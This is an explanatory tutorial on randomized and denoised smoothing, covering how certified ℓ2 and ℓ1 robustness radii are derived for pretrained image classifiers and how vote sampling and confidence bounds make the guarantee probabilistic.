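# Randomized and denoised smoothing: certifying pretrained models without redesigning them

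## What a robustness certificate is, and why smoothing fits any model

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Modern neural networks do this accurately on ordinary images, but an attacker can make most of them give a wrong answer by computing a change to the input that is too small for a person to notice. An input altered this way is an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer for a particular input. Randomized smoothing produces such guarantees by running a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returning the majority answer. Denoised smoothing first passes each copy through a model that removes noise, so engineers can certify a classifier that someone else has already trained.

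Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently described adversarial examples in 2013 and 2014. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that the perturbations that create them take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. Testing a model on ordinary noisy data therefore reveals little about how it performs against an attacker searching for the worst case.

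### Measuring a change to an input

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation, written δ, is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to it. Three measures of a perturbation's size are common. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. The ℓ0 "norm" (not strictly a norm) is the number of entries that change. The perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), for example, has an ℓ2 size of 0.5, an ℓ∞ size of 0.4 and an ℓ0 size of 2.

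Different attacks are small in different measures. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a sticker in a self-driving car's field of view as an ℓ0 attack, because it changes few pixels but can change them by any amount. A shift in lighting changes every pixel slightly, so it is small in ℓ∞. The measure that matters most in smoothing is ℓ2. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 on the usual range of 0 to 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving every value by one step out of 255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.5, and turning a ten-by-ten patch from black to white gives about 17.

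The perturbation set is the set of changes a certificate covers, most often all δ with ℓ2 norm below some radius R. The certificate guarantees nothing about changes outside that set, and Lecuyer and colleagues note that some attacks do not fit any norm bound.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Most defences against adversarial examples are empirical. The most successful is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data. If the best available attack then fails on some input, the developer knows only that this attack failed. Lecuyer and colleagues recount how such defences failed. One group proposed a technique called distillation, and another soon broke it. Others argued that the slight rotation and scaling caused by real camera movements would spoil adversarial examples, but attackers then built examples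 that survive both.

A certified defence proves that a model's answer stays the same at every point of the perturbation set, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Brau and colleagues observe that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate of radius r or more. This gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, while running actual attacks gives an upper bound.

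The gap between floor and ceiling depends on the method of proof. Every certification method has to be sound, meaning that no certificate is false (smoothing allows a small, chosen failure probability). Few are complete, meaning that every robust input gets a certificate. The exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, so the method computes a bound guaranteed to be at least as pessimistic. Suppose the correct class would still lead the next-highest class by 0.2 under the worst allowed perturbation, but the method underestimates this lead by 0.3. The computed lead is −0.1, which is compatible with an adversarial example, so the method issues no certificate even though no adversarial example exists. An input without a certificate may therefore still be robust.

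### Why most proofs depend on the architecture

The most direct way to prove robustness is to write the network as a set of constraints and give them to a solver. The ReLU, the most common unit in image networks, passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative splits the problem into two cases, so fifty of them can create up to 2^50 combinations. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, puts the practical limit at roughly 100,000 neurons for networks trained to be easy to verify, and at about 10,000 neurons and six layers for other networks.

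Conservative methods give up exactness for speed. The simplest, interval bound propagation, starts from the range each input value can take and computes, layer by layer, a range for each neuron. These ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons in a layer both equal x. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2. The excess carries into the following layer and grows. Tighter methods track linear relations between neurons and compute narrower ranges, but Li and colleagues report that they too certify nothing useful beyond about ten layers.

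Such a proof also needs a bounding rule for every kind of operation in the network. Rules for ReLUs are simple, but transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models, contain operations that are much harder to bound tightly. Leading verification tools do accept transformers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual competition, lists a vision-transformer benchmark with two networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its proposers limited the networks to two and three layers and replaced the standard normalization step because transformers are so difficult to verify. The task was to prove robustness to a change of one step out of 255 per colour value on 32-by-32 images, which the two networks classify with about 60% accuracy. The competition also included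 an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but with 18 test cases and an average of twenty minutes allowed for each.

Another family of proofs bounds how sensitive the whole network is to changes in its input. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. When L is known, one run of the network is enough for an ℓ2 certificate, whose radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2·L. For an ordinary network, the easy way to bound L is to multiply the constants of the layers, but the product can quickly become very large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, so a gap of 5 certifies a radius of only about 0.003, less than one step in a single pixel value. Standard attention layers, the core of a transformer, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

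The solution is to design each layer to have a constant of 1. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, have since trained sensitivity-bounded networks of one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. The larger one, tuned for radius 1, classifies 41.0% of test images correctly and certifies 22.4% at that radius. Its guarantee is deterministic and takes a single run. But the network is a purpose-built design with neither attention nor convolution, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing an ordinary convolutional network, a ResNet-50, had already certified 37% at radius 1 in 2019, with 57% accuracy on clean images.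 It required 100,000 runs per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

So large networks can now have deterministic certificates if they are built for the purpose. Deterministic certification remains a problem for existing models whose architectures were chosen for other reasons, and smoothing has an advantage for these models.

### A second classifier built from the first

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, an ordinary model of any architecture, and builds from it a smoothed classifier g. Given an input x, g returns the class that f gives most often when random Gaussian noise falls on x:

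g(x) = the class c that maximizes P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of the input.

Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the noise as drowning out the perturbation δ. How well it does this depends on the size of δ compared with σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each direction, because only the noise component along δ can hide δ. Comparing δ with the total length of the noise vector overstates the protection. With σ = 0.5 on a 224-by-224 colour image, a typical noise vector has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1, but the noise is spread over some 150,000 independent directions.

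Adding noise to x and to x + δ produces two clouds of noisy images, which mostly overlap if δ is short compared with σ. The total variation distance between the clouds is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of images. For σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.25, it is just under 0.20. The images that f assigns to a given class are one such set, so the perturbation can change any class's vote share by at most 20 percentage points. A class with 75% of the votes at x therefore keeps at least 55% at x + δ and still wins.

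That argument doesn't depend on how f works. f could be a transformer, a decision tree, or a model behind a paid interface whose weights are private. It could also be several programs run in sequence, so a denoiser followed by a pretrained classifier counts as a base classifier. Verification, by contrast, requires access to a model's internals and often needs adapting for new kinds of layer (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*).

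The certificate applies only to g. f may still have an adversarial example well inside the certified radius around x, so running f once on the unmodified input, as is usual in deployment, gets no protection from the certificate. The two classifiers also differ in accuracy. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, g classified 67% of clean images correctly at σ = 0.25 but only 44% at σ = 1.00, because heavier noise destroys more of the image.

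The overlap argument holds for any f, but it is useful only if f mostly classifies noisy images correctly. A network trained on clean photographs was not trained on images this noisy, and Cohen and colleagues note that it will not necessarily learn to classify them correctly. Smoothing thus replaces the problem of resisting an adversary with the easier one of classifying well under random noise.

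### From heuristic to tight bound, 2017 to 2019

The idea of voting over noisy copies came before the proof. Cao and Gong in 2017 and Liu and colleagues in 2018 proposed similar schemes as defences without guarantees.

Lecuyer and colleagues supplied the first guarantee in 2018, under the name PixelDP. They derived it from differential privacy, a theory of how to randomize a computation on a database so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of results. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the randomized classifier satisfies the privacy condition, a small perturbation can change the average score of each class by no more than a known amount, so the top class keeps the highest score if its lead is large enough. They also trained the first certified model for ImageNet, with a method that anticipated denoised smoothing. They placed a small,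 separately trained noisy auto-encoder (a network that learns to reproduce its own input) in front of a pretrained Inception-v3 network, which they then fine-tuned briefly. The combined model reached 60% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

Later that year, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a larger radius for the same procedure using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They stressed that the noise has to be present when the classifier is in use; an earlier proposal to add it only during training had not worked.

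Both radii were smaller than they needed to be. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved the largest ℓ2 radius that anyone can certify for Gaussian noise from the vote shares alone. Their proof gives a stronger guarantee for the same model and the same votes. When the top class has 90% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.39σ, that of Li and colleagues about 1.03σ, and that of Cohen and colleagues 1.28σ.

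### The steps in order

Certifying a model by smoothing comes down to five steps.

1. Choose the perturbation set and the noise. Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 changes and Laplace noise suits ℓ1 changes (the sum of the absolute changes), while text calls for masking or deleting words. A larger σ allows larger radii but costs accuracy.
2. Prepare the model so that it classifies noisy inputs well, by training it on noisy data, by putting a denoiser in front of it, or both.
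3. Sample: run f on many noisy copies of the input and count the votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image for a certificate; Zargarbashi and colleagues take 2,000 as typical.
4. Compute the radius from a cautious estimate of p_A, and abstain if the votes do not settle which class is ahead.
5. Check the result: that the statistics are sound, that the perturbation set matches the threat, and that the system in use really is g, with the same noise level as in the certificate.

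## Computing the certified radius from the votes

A class with a large enough lead keeps it when the input moves a little. A certificate needs the exact distance at which that lead could disappear, and Cohen and colleagues give a formula for it. Let p_A be the top-class probability, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, the class that f returns second most often under noise. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

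R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer of g at x. This holds for any f, even a random function, and also with an underestimate of p_A and an overestimate of p_B, which matters because sampling gives only estimates.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from this distribution falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability p and returns the z for which Φ(z) = p. Half the curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. Φ⁻¹(0.80) is about 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.99) about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) about 3.09. The curve is symmetric about 0, so probabilities below 0.5 give the corresponding negative values. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

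Most implementations use a shorter version. All the other classes together receive 1 − p_A of the votes, so p_B can't be larger than that. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B gives

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

At σ = 0.5, a class with 99% of the votes gets a radius of about 1.16, and a class with 80% gets about 0.42. At σ = 0.25, 99% of the votes gives about 0.58. The radius grows faster as the vote share approaches 100%. At σ = 0.5, going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38 to the radius, about as much as going from 50% to 78%.

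The short version gives a smaller radius, or none, when the votes are scattered across several classes. If the top class has 40% and the runner-up 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.51σ, while the short one gives no certificate because 40% is less than half. Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because they found that the remaining votes mostly go to a single runner-up. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) remark in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that many earlier papers state their guarantees with p_B but leave it out of their code.

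### The proof for two classes

Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and f returns A on a share p_A > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x. An attacker adds a perturbation δ of length s to x. The attack fails if f still returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ.

The only known fact about f is its vote share at x, and many functions have the same share. The proof uses the worst case among them, which is the function that returns A least often around x + δ. If this function returns A more than half the time there, so does f.

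In the worst case, f assigns A a region of input space where noise around x lands with probability p_A, but noise around x + δ lands as rarely as possible. Every point z has one density under the noise around x and another under the noise around x + δ. The ratio of the second density to the first is the amount of probability A keeps at x + δ for each unit it has at x. The worst region therefore contains the points with the lowest ratios, up to a total probability of p_A under the noise around x. Any other region with the same total replaces some of these points with points that have higher ratios, so swapping them back would lower A's vote at x + δ.

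This argument comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics about the best way to decide which of two distributions a sample came from.

For Gaussian noise the ratio is simple. Let t be the position of z along the direction of δ, with x at t = 0 and x + δ at t = s. Then

ratio = exp( (2st − s²) / 2σ² ).

It depends only on t, and it rises as t rises. The points with the lowest ratios are therefore all the points with t below some cutoff. The region for A is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so the worst f is a linear classifier. The rest is arithmetic:

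1. Under noise around x, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The region has probability p_A if the cutoff lies at t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
2. Under noise around x + δ, t has mean s. The probability of falling below the same cutoff is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ ).
3. This is more than one half exactly when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ is positive, which means s < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the boundary of the worst classifier lies 1.16 away from x. A perturbation of length 0.5 can lower A's share to no less than 91%, and one of length 1.0 to no less than 63%. At length 1.16, the share can fall to 50%. The simpler argument from the overlap of the two noise clouds would certify a radius of only 0.66, because it subtracts the largest loss possible for any class, and a class that starts with 99% of the votes can't lose that much.

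With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies separately to A and the runner-up B. A's share at x + δ is at least Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ ), and B's share is at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s/σ ). These bounds are equal when s equals the R of the full formula, which has a factor of one half because A's bound falls while B's rises as s grows.

The number of pixels appears nowhere in the formula, because only the noise component along δ enters the proof.

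### In what sense the radius is tight

The worst-case classifier in the proof also shows that no method can certify a larger radius from the votes alone. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every perturbation δ longer than R, there is a linear classifier of this kind that gives the same votes at x as f, but whose smoothed version changes its answer at x + δ, provided that p_A + p_B ≤ 1. A method that used the votes to certify any larger set containing the ball of radius R, whatever its shape, would therefore issue a false certificate for one of these classifiers.

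Tightness in this sense does not determine how robust a particular g is. If f is itself a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing changes none of its answers, and R equals the true distance to the boundary for every σ. But Cohen and colleagues also construct a case in which R is far smaller than the true radius. The input is one-dimensional, σ = 1, and f returns B within 0.61 of the point x and A everywhere else. At x, A receives 54% of the votes, which certifies a radius of 0.1. Moving away from x in either direction only increases A's share, so g returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

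Real networks are somewhere in between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 on images that it had classified correctly and certified. They found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. So for about half of the images, the certified radius is more than half of the true robust distance. The attack's failure on the other images doesn't prove that they have no adversarial examples within 2R.

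Certifying a larger radius for the same model requires more information about it. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the radius above as the tightest that can be derived from the vote share under one noise distribution, and adds the vote share under a second. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead adds a bound on the base classifier's Lipschitz constant. This bound rules out the abrupt jump at the worst-case classifier's boundary, so the new radius is never smaller than the old one. But pretrained networks rarely come with a useful Lipschitz bound, so the method loses some of its independence from architecture.

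### The same theorem as a limit on slope

Salman, Yang and colleagues gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). They showed that if p(x) is the share of noisy votes that a class receives at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most s/σ when x moves by a distance s, which means it has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Levine, Singla and Feizi independently proved the same fact in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019).

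When the input moves a distance s, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by at most s/σ, and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's probability rises by at most s/σ. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2s/σ, so it can't close before s reaches σ/2 times the original gap, which is the certified radius R.

The transformation by Φ⁻¹ is necessary because the vote share can change much faster when the vote is close than when it is lopsided. A step of 0.01σ can lower a share of 50% by about 0.4 percentage points, but a share of 99% by only about 0.03. A single slope limit for the raw vote share must assume the fastest rate everywhere. Salman and colleagues derive a simple limit of this kind and note that it never certifies a radius above about 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote. The sharpest possible limit doubles that maximum to 1.25σ. With Φ⁻¹, the radius grows without bound as p_A approaches 1.

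Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing imposes the same kind of constraint as purpose-built Lipschitz networks, but does so by averaging over noise, and that the Lipschitz constant depends only on σ and so is the same for any base model. The developer has to estimate p_A by sampling because it has no usable formula for a neural network.

### Choosing the noise level

Raising σ can enlarge or shrink the certified radius, because R is proportional to σ but p_A usually falls as σ rises. For example, an image with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.5 has a radius of 1.16. At σ = 1.0, the same radius requires 88% of the votes. Doubling σ therefore enlarges the radius if f still gives the top class more than 88% under the heavier noise, and shrinks it if the share is lower. For a linear classifier, the two effects cancel exactly.

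Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on ImageNet in 2019. They trained a separate ResNet-50 at each noise level and certified 500 test images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at each ℓ2 radius, and the radius-0 column shows the ordinary accuracy of g.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
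| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The best σ depends on the radius the user cares about. It is 0.25 for a radius of 0.5 (49%), 0.50 for a radius of 1.0 (37%) and 1.00 for a radius of 3.0 (12%). With only 500 images, each percentage has a standard error of up to about two points, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

The zeros in the table come from the finite number of samples. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p_A stays below 1, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, so no input can be certified at radius 1.0.

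Later in 2019, Salman and colleagues raised the best figures to 56% at radius 0.5, 45% at 1.0 and 20% at 3.0. They used the same architecture and certification procedure and changed only the training, so the whole gain came from a base classifier that votes more consistently under noise. Both sets of results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that the formula allows only two ways to increase the certified radius, which are to raise p_A at the same σ or raise σ at the same p_A.

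Image size also affects the choice of σ. Averaging each four-by-four block of pixels turns a noisy 224-by-224 image into a 56-by-56 one and divides the noise level by four. Noise of σ = 0.5 on the large image therefore destroys no more information than σ = 0.125 does on the small one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that higher resolution permits a larger σ, and with it larger radii. In their experiments, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowered ordinary accuracy from 77% to 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes, and from 67% to 44% on ImageNet. This supports their conclusion only weakly, because the two experiments used different networks and tasks.

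The proof doesn't directly allow picking the best σ for each image separately, because it compares noise of the same σ around x and around x + δ, and an attacker's perturbation might change which σ the system picks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that σ may vary between inputs if it stays constant throughout a ball around x. The certified radius is then the smaller of that ball's radius and the usual R.

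### Noise for other norms

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it is the same in every direction, so the worst case depends only on the Euclidean length of δ. For the ℓ1 norm, Yang and colleagues give a tight formula for Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise drawn independently for each coordinate. The radius is the value that the noise in a single coordinate falls below with probability p_A.

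- For Gaussian noise this is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) again, because the worst ℓ1 perturbation puts the whole change into one coordinate, where its ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes are equal.
- For Laplace noise with scale b, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of 0, it is b · ln( 1 / (2(1 − p_A)) ).
- For uniform noise between −λ and λ it is 2λ(p_A − ½).

Which of the three noise distributions gives the largest ℓ1 radius depends on the votes. With all three scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the radius at p_A = 0.80 is 1.04 for uniform noise, 0.84 for Gaussian and 0.65 for Laplace. At p_A = 0.99 the order reverses, with 1.70 for uniform, 2.33 for Gaussian and 2.77 for Laplace. In the ImageNet experiments of Yang and colleagues, uniform noise did better than the earlier Laplace results at every reported radius. Uniform noise certified 55% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at a radius of 4, compared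 with 48% and 14% for Laplace.

Uniform noise fills a cube with sides of length 2λ. If the cube moves a distance s along one axis, it still overlaps a fraction 1 − s/(2λ) of its original volume. The vote share therefore changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of ℓ1 distance, and calculating the radius doesn't require Φ⁻¹. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) builds on this property to produce ℓ1 certificates without random sampling.

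The choice of noise matters much less for the ℓ∞ norm because, as Yang and colleagues prove, no noise distribution can certify large ℓ∞ radii on high-dimensional inputs from vote shares alone.

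## Estimating the vote and stating the probabilistic guarantee

The radius formula uses p_A, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. An exact calculation would require finding every region of input space that f assigns to the winning class and adding up their Gaussian probabilities. For a two-class linear classifier, the winning class occupies a single region with a flat boundary, and Φ gives its probability. But a ReLU network divides its input space into an enormous number of pieces, and for a 224-by-224 colour image that space has 150,528 dimensions.

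Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, studied the closely related task of counting the inputs on a fine grid for which a network breaks a stated rule. They proved that this problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any such input exists. Their exact algorithm keeps halving the input space until a verifier can show that each part breaks the rule everywhere or nowhere. It found 8,951 violations among 10,201 grid points on a toy network with two inputs, but it is too slow to use even on moderately large networks.

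Sampling avoids this problem. The fraction of noisy copies that f assigns to a class estimates that class's probability, with an error that depends on the number of copies, not the number of pixels. With 100,000 copies, the standard error is at most 0.16 percentage points. But an estimate can still be too high, which makes the radius too large.

### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues use a procedure called CERTIFY to keep that risk below a chosen failure probability α. It needs two sample sizes, n₀ and n, in addition to f, σ and the input x. They used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

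1. Add noise to n₀ copies of x, run f on each, and count the votes.
2. Take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
3. Set those votes aside, draw n fresh noisy copies, and let k be the number on which f returns the candidate.
4. Compute from k and n a lower confidence bound, p_low, on the candidate's true probability.
5. If p_low is above 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain.

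Step 4 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound (1934), which sets p_low to the smallest true probability p for which the chance of k or more votes in n draws exceeds α. Software computes it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. The more familiar "estimate minus three standard errors" would be dangerous here because the estimated standard error is zero when all n votes agree. The rule would then put p_A at 1 and certify an infinite radius.

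The guarantee follows because the probability that p_low exceeds the candidate's true probability is at most α. Otherwise, p_low is a valid lower bound, and the radius theorem holds for any such bound.

CERTIFY is still the usual method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the typical practice as drawing a small pilot sample and then a much larger one. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same two steps for perceptual hashes, which are short codes that let software recognise near-copies of an image.

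### Why the class and the count need separate samples

The class that leads a sample probably leads partly by luck, so estimating its share from the same votes that picked it tends to overstate that share, even though using all the votes for both steps seems more efficient. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) illustrates this "winner's curse" with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans. The leading candidate had 31%, and because he was leading, the poll more likely than not overstated his support.

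Suppose f splits its votes on noisy copies of x evenly between classes A and B, so the true radius is zero. If the analyst names A in advance, p_low exceeds 1/2 in at most 0.1% of runs. If the analyst instead names whichever class is ahead after counting, an unusually high count for either class produces a false certificate, and the limit rises to 0.2%. Counting votes on a fresh sample keeps the limit at 0.1% because the candidate class is fixed before that count starts.

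A bad first sample slightly reduces the number of certificates but cannot make them less reliable. If step 2 picks the wrong class, that class usually has less than half of the probability, so step 5 abstains. With two classes and p_A = 0.55, a first sample of 100 picks the wrong class about 16% of the time, but abstaining then loses a radius of only 0.13σ. With p_A = 0.70, the first sample almost never picks the wrong class.

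The short formula needs only one bound. The longer formula also needs an upper bound on the runner-up class, which isn't known in advance. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* therefore computes bounds for all c classes and allows each a failure probability of α/c. This Bonferroni correction is valid even though the counts depend on each other. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it allows each class a failure probability of one in a million, which makes every margin of error about 50% wider.

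### One input from votes to radius

In an example with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the classifier labels most of the first 100 copies "hummingbird", so that becomes the candidate. It gives the same label to 99,000 of the 100,000 fresh copies. The raw share of 0.99 would give a radius of 1.163. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 0.98899, and Φ⁻¹(0.98899) ≈ 2.29, so the certified radius is 1.145, which is less than 2% smaller.

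The same vote share gives a smaller radius with fewer copies. With 9,900 votes out of 10,000 the radius is 1.11, with 990 out of 1,000 it is 0.99, and with 99 out of 100 it is 0.67. With fewer copies, a class also needs a larger share of the votes to get any certificate. To push p_low above 1/2, it needs 66 votes out of 100, but only about 50,490 out of 100,000.

### The ceiling set by the number of samples

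When all n votes agree, an outcome with probability pⁿ, setting pⁿ = α gives the lower bound p_low = α^(1/n). No other vote count gives a higher bound, so the largest radius CERTIFY can return is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this maximum for α = 0.001.

| Samples n | Best p_low | Ceiling | at σ = 0.25 | at σ = 0.50 | at σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
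| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples raises the maximum certified radius by less than the one before. A maximum of 3σ requires about 5,100 samples, 4σ about 218,000 and 5σ about 24 million. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, even for a base classifier that returns the same class for every input and whose smoothed version is therefore robust at any distance.

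The zeros in the earlier ImageNet table come from this ceiling. Every image with a unanimous vote gets the same radius, so these images all fail certification once the required radius passes the ceiling. A plot of certified accuracy therefore falls gradually and then drops abruptly to zero. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of images at radius 0.75 and none at 1.0. This is not evidence that those images have adversarial examples at that distance.

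Published results therefore depend on n as well as on the model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, drew 100,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 but only 10,000 on ImageNet. At α = 0.001, the largest radius they could certify on ImageNet was 3.20, just above the largest they report, 3.0. Small radii need far fewer samples. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses 20 votes to pick the class and 200 for the bound. This limits its radius to 1.83σ, or 0.46 at its lowest noise level, and it certifies radii of 0.05 to 0.15. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, estimate that using ten to a hundred times fewer samples usually reduces the radius by about 20%.

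Part of the ceiling comes from the Clopper-Pearson bound itself. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that n votes have only n + 1 possible counts, so the bound can take only n + 1 values and is usually lower than α requires. The problem is greatest near p = 1. If the true probability p lies above α^(1/n), the bound never exceeds it, so the actual failure rate is zero instead of 0.1%. Voráček's version also draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds, which makes the failure rate exactly α for every p. For a unanimous vote, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). This is the best possible bound in a precise sense, but the practical gain is modest. With 100,000 votes, a draw of W = 0.5 raises the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. Much larger radii need a very small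 W, and a draw below α gives an infinite radius.

### What the failure probability covers

α limits one thing, which is the chance, over the noise drawn for one input, that CERTIFY returns a false certificate for that input. It is neither the chance that an attack succeeds nor the share of wrong answers. Nor does it describe a finished certificate, which is simply true or false. As Voráček notes, a confidence interval promises nothing after the fact about any individual estimate; it limits how often the method goes wrong over repeated runs.

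When the method certifies too large a radius, the excess is usually very small. In the hummingbird example with a true p_A of 0.99, a radius too large by more than 0.006 would occur in about one run in 50,000. A real network's true robust distance is also often larger than the theorem's radius, so g may still keep its answer throughout the ball.

Failures do add up over many inputs. At α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 inputs allows up to ten false certificates on average, and the chance of at least one could be as high as 99.995%. Zargarbashi and colleagues run their smoothing baseline at α = 0.05, which would allow 500. (They also propose marginal guarantees, which limit the error rate averaged over inputs and promise nothing for a particular one.)

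For a figure such as "49% certified accuracy", a few false certificates hardly matter. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for them. If Y of m test inputs are correct and certified, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy is at least

(1/(1−α)) · ( Y/m − α − √(2α(1−α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ).

With α = ρ = 0.001 and 500 images, the correction lowers 49% to 48%. With 10,000 images, it is about a fifth of a percentage point. Most papers leave it out.

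Someone who needs every certificate to hold at once can use a union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. If each of 10,000 certifications is run at α = 0.0000001, all of them hold with probability at least 99.9%. This smaller α reduces the hummingbird radius from 1.145 to 1.133, and the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

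The same issue arises within a single image when a model labels every pixel, because each label needs its own test. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes that the correction leaves fewer pixels with a certified label. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) recommends the Holm correction. It tests the strongest cases first, relaxes the threshold with each test, and is never worse than dividing α equally.

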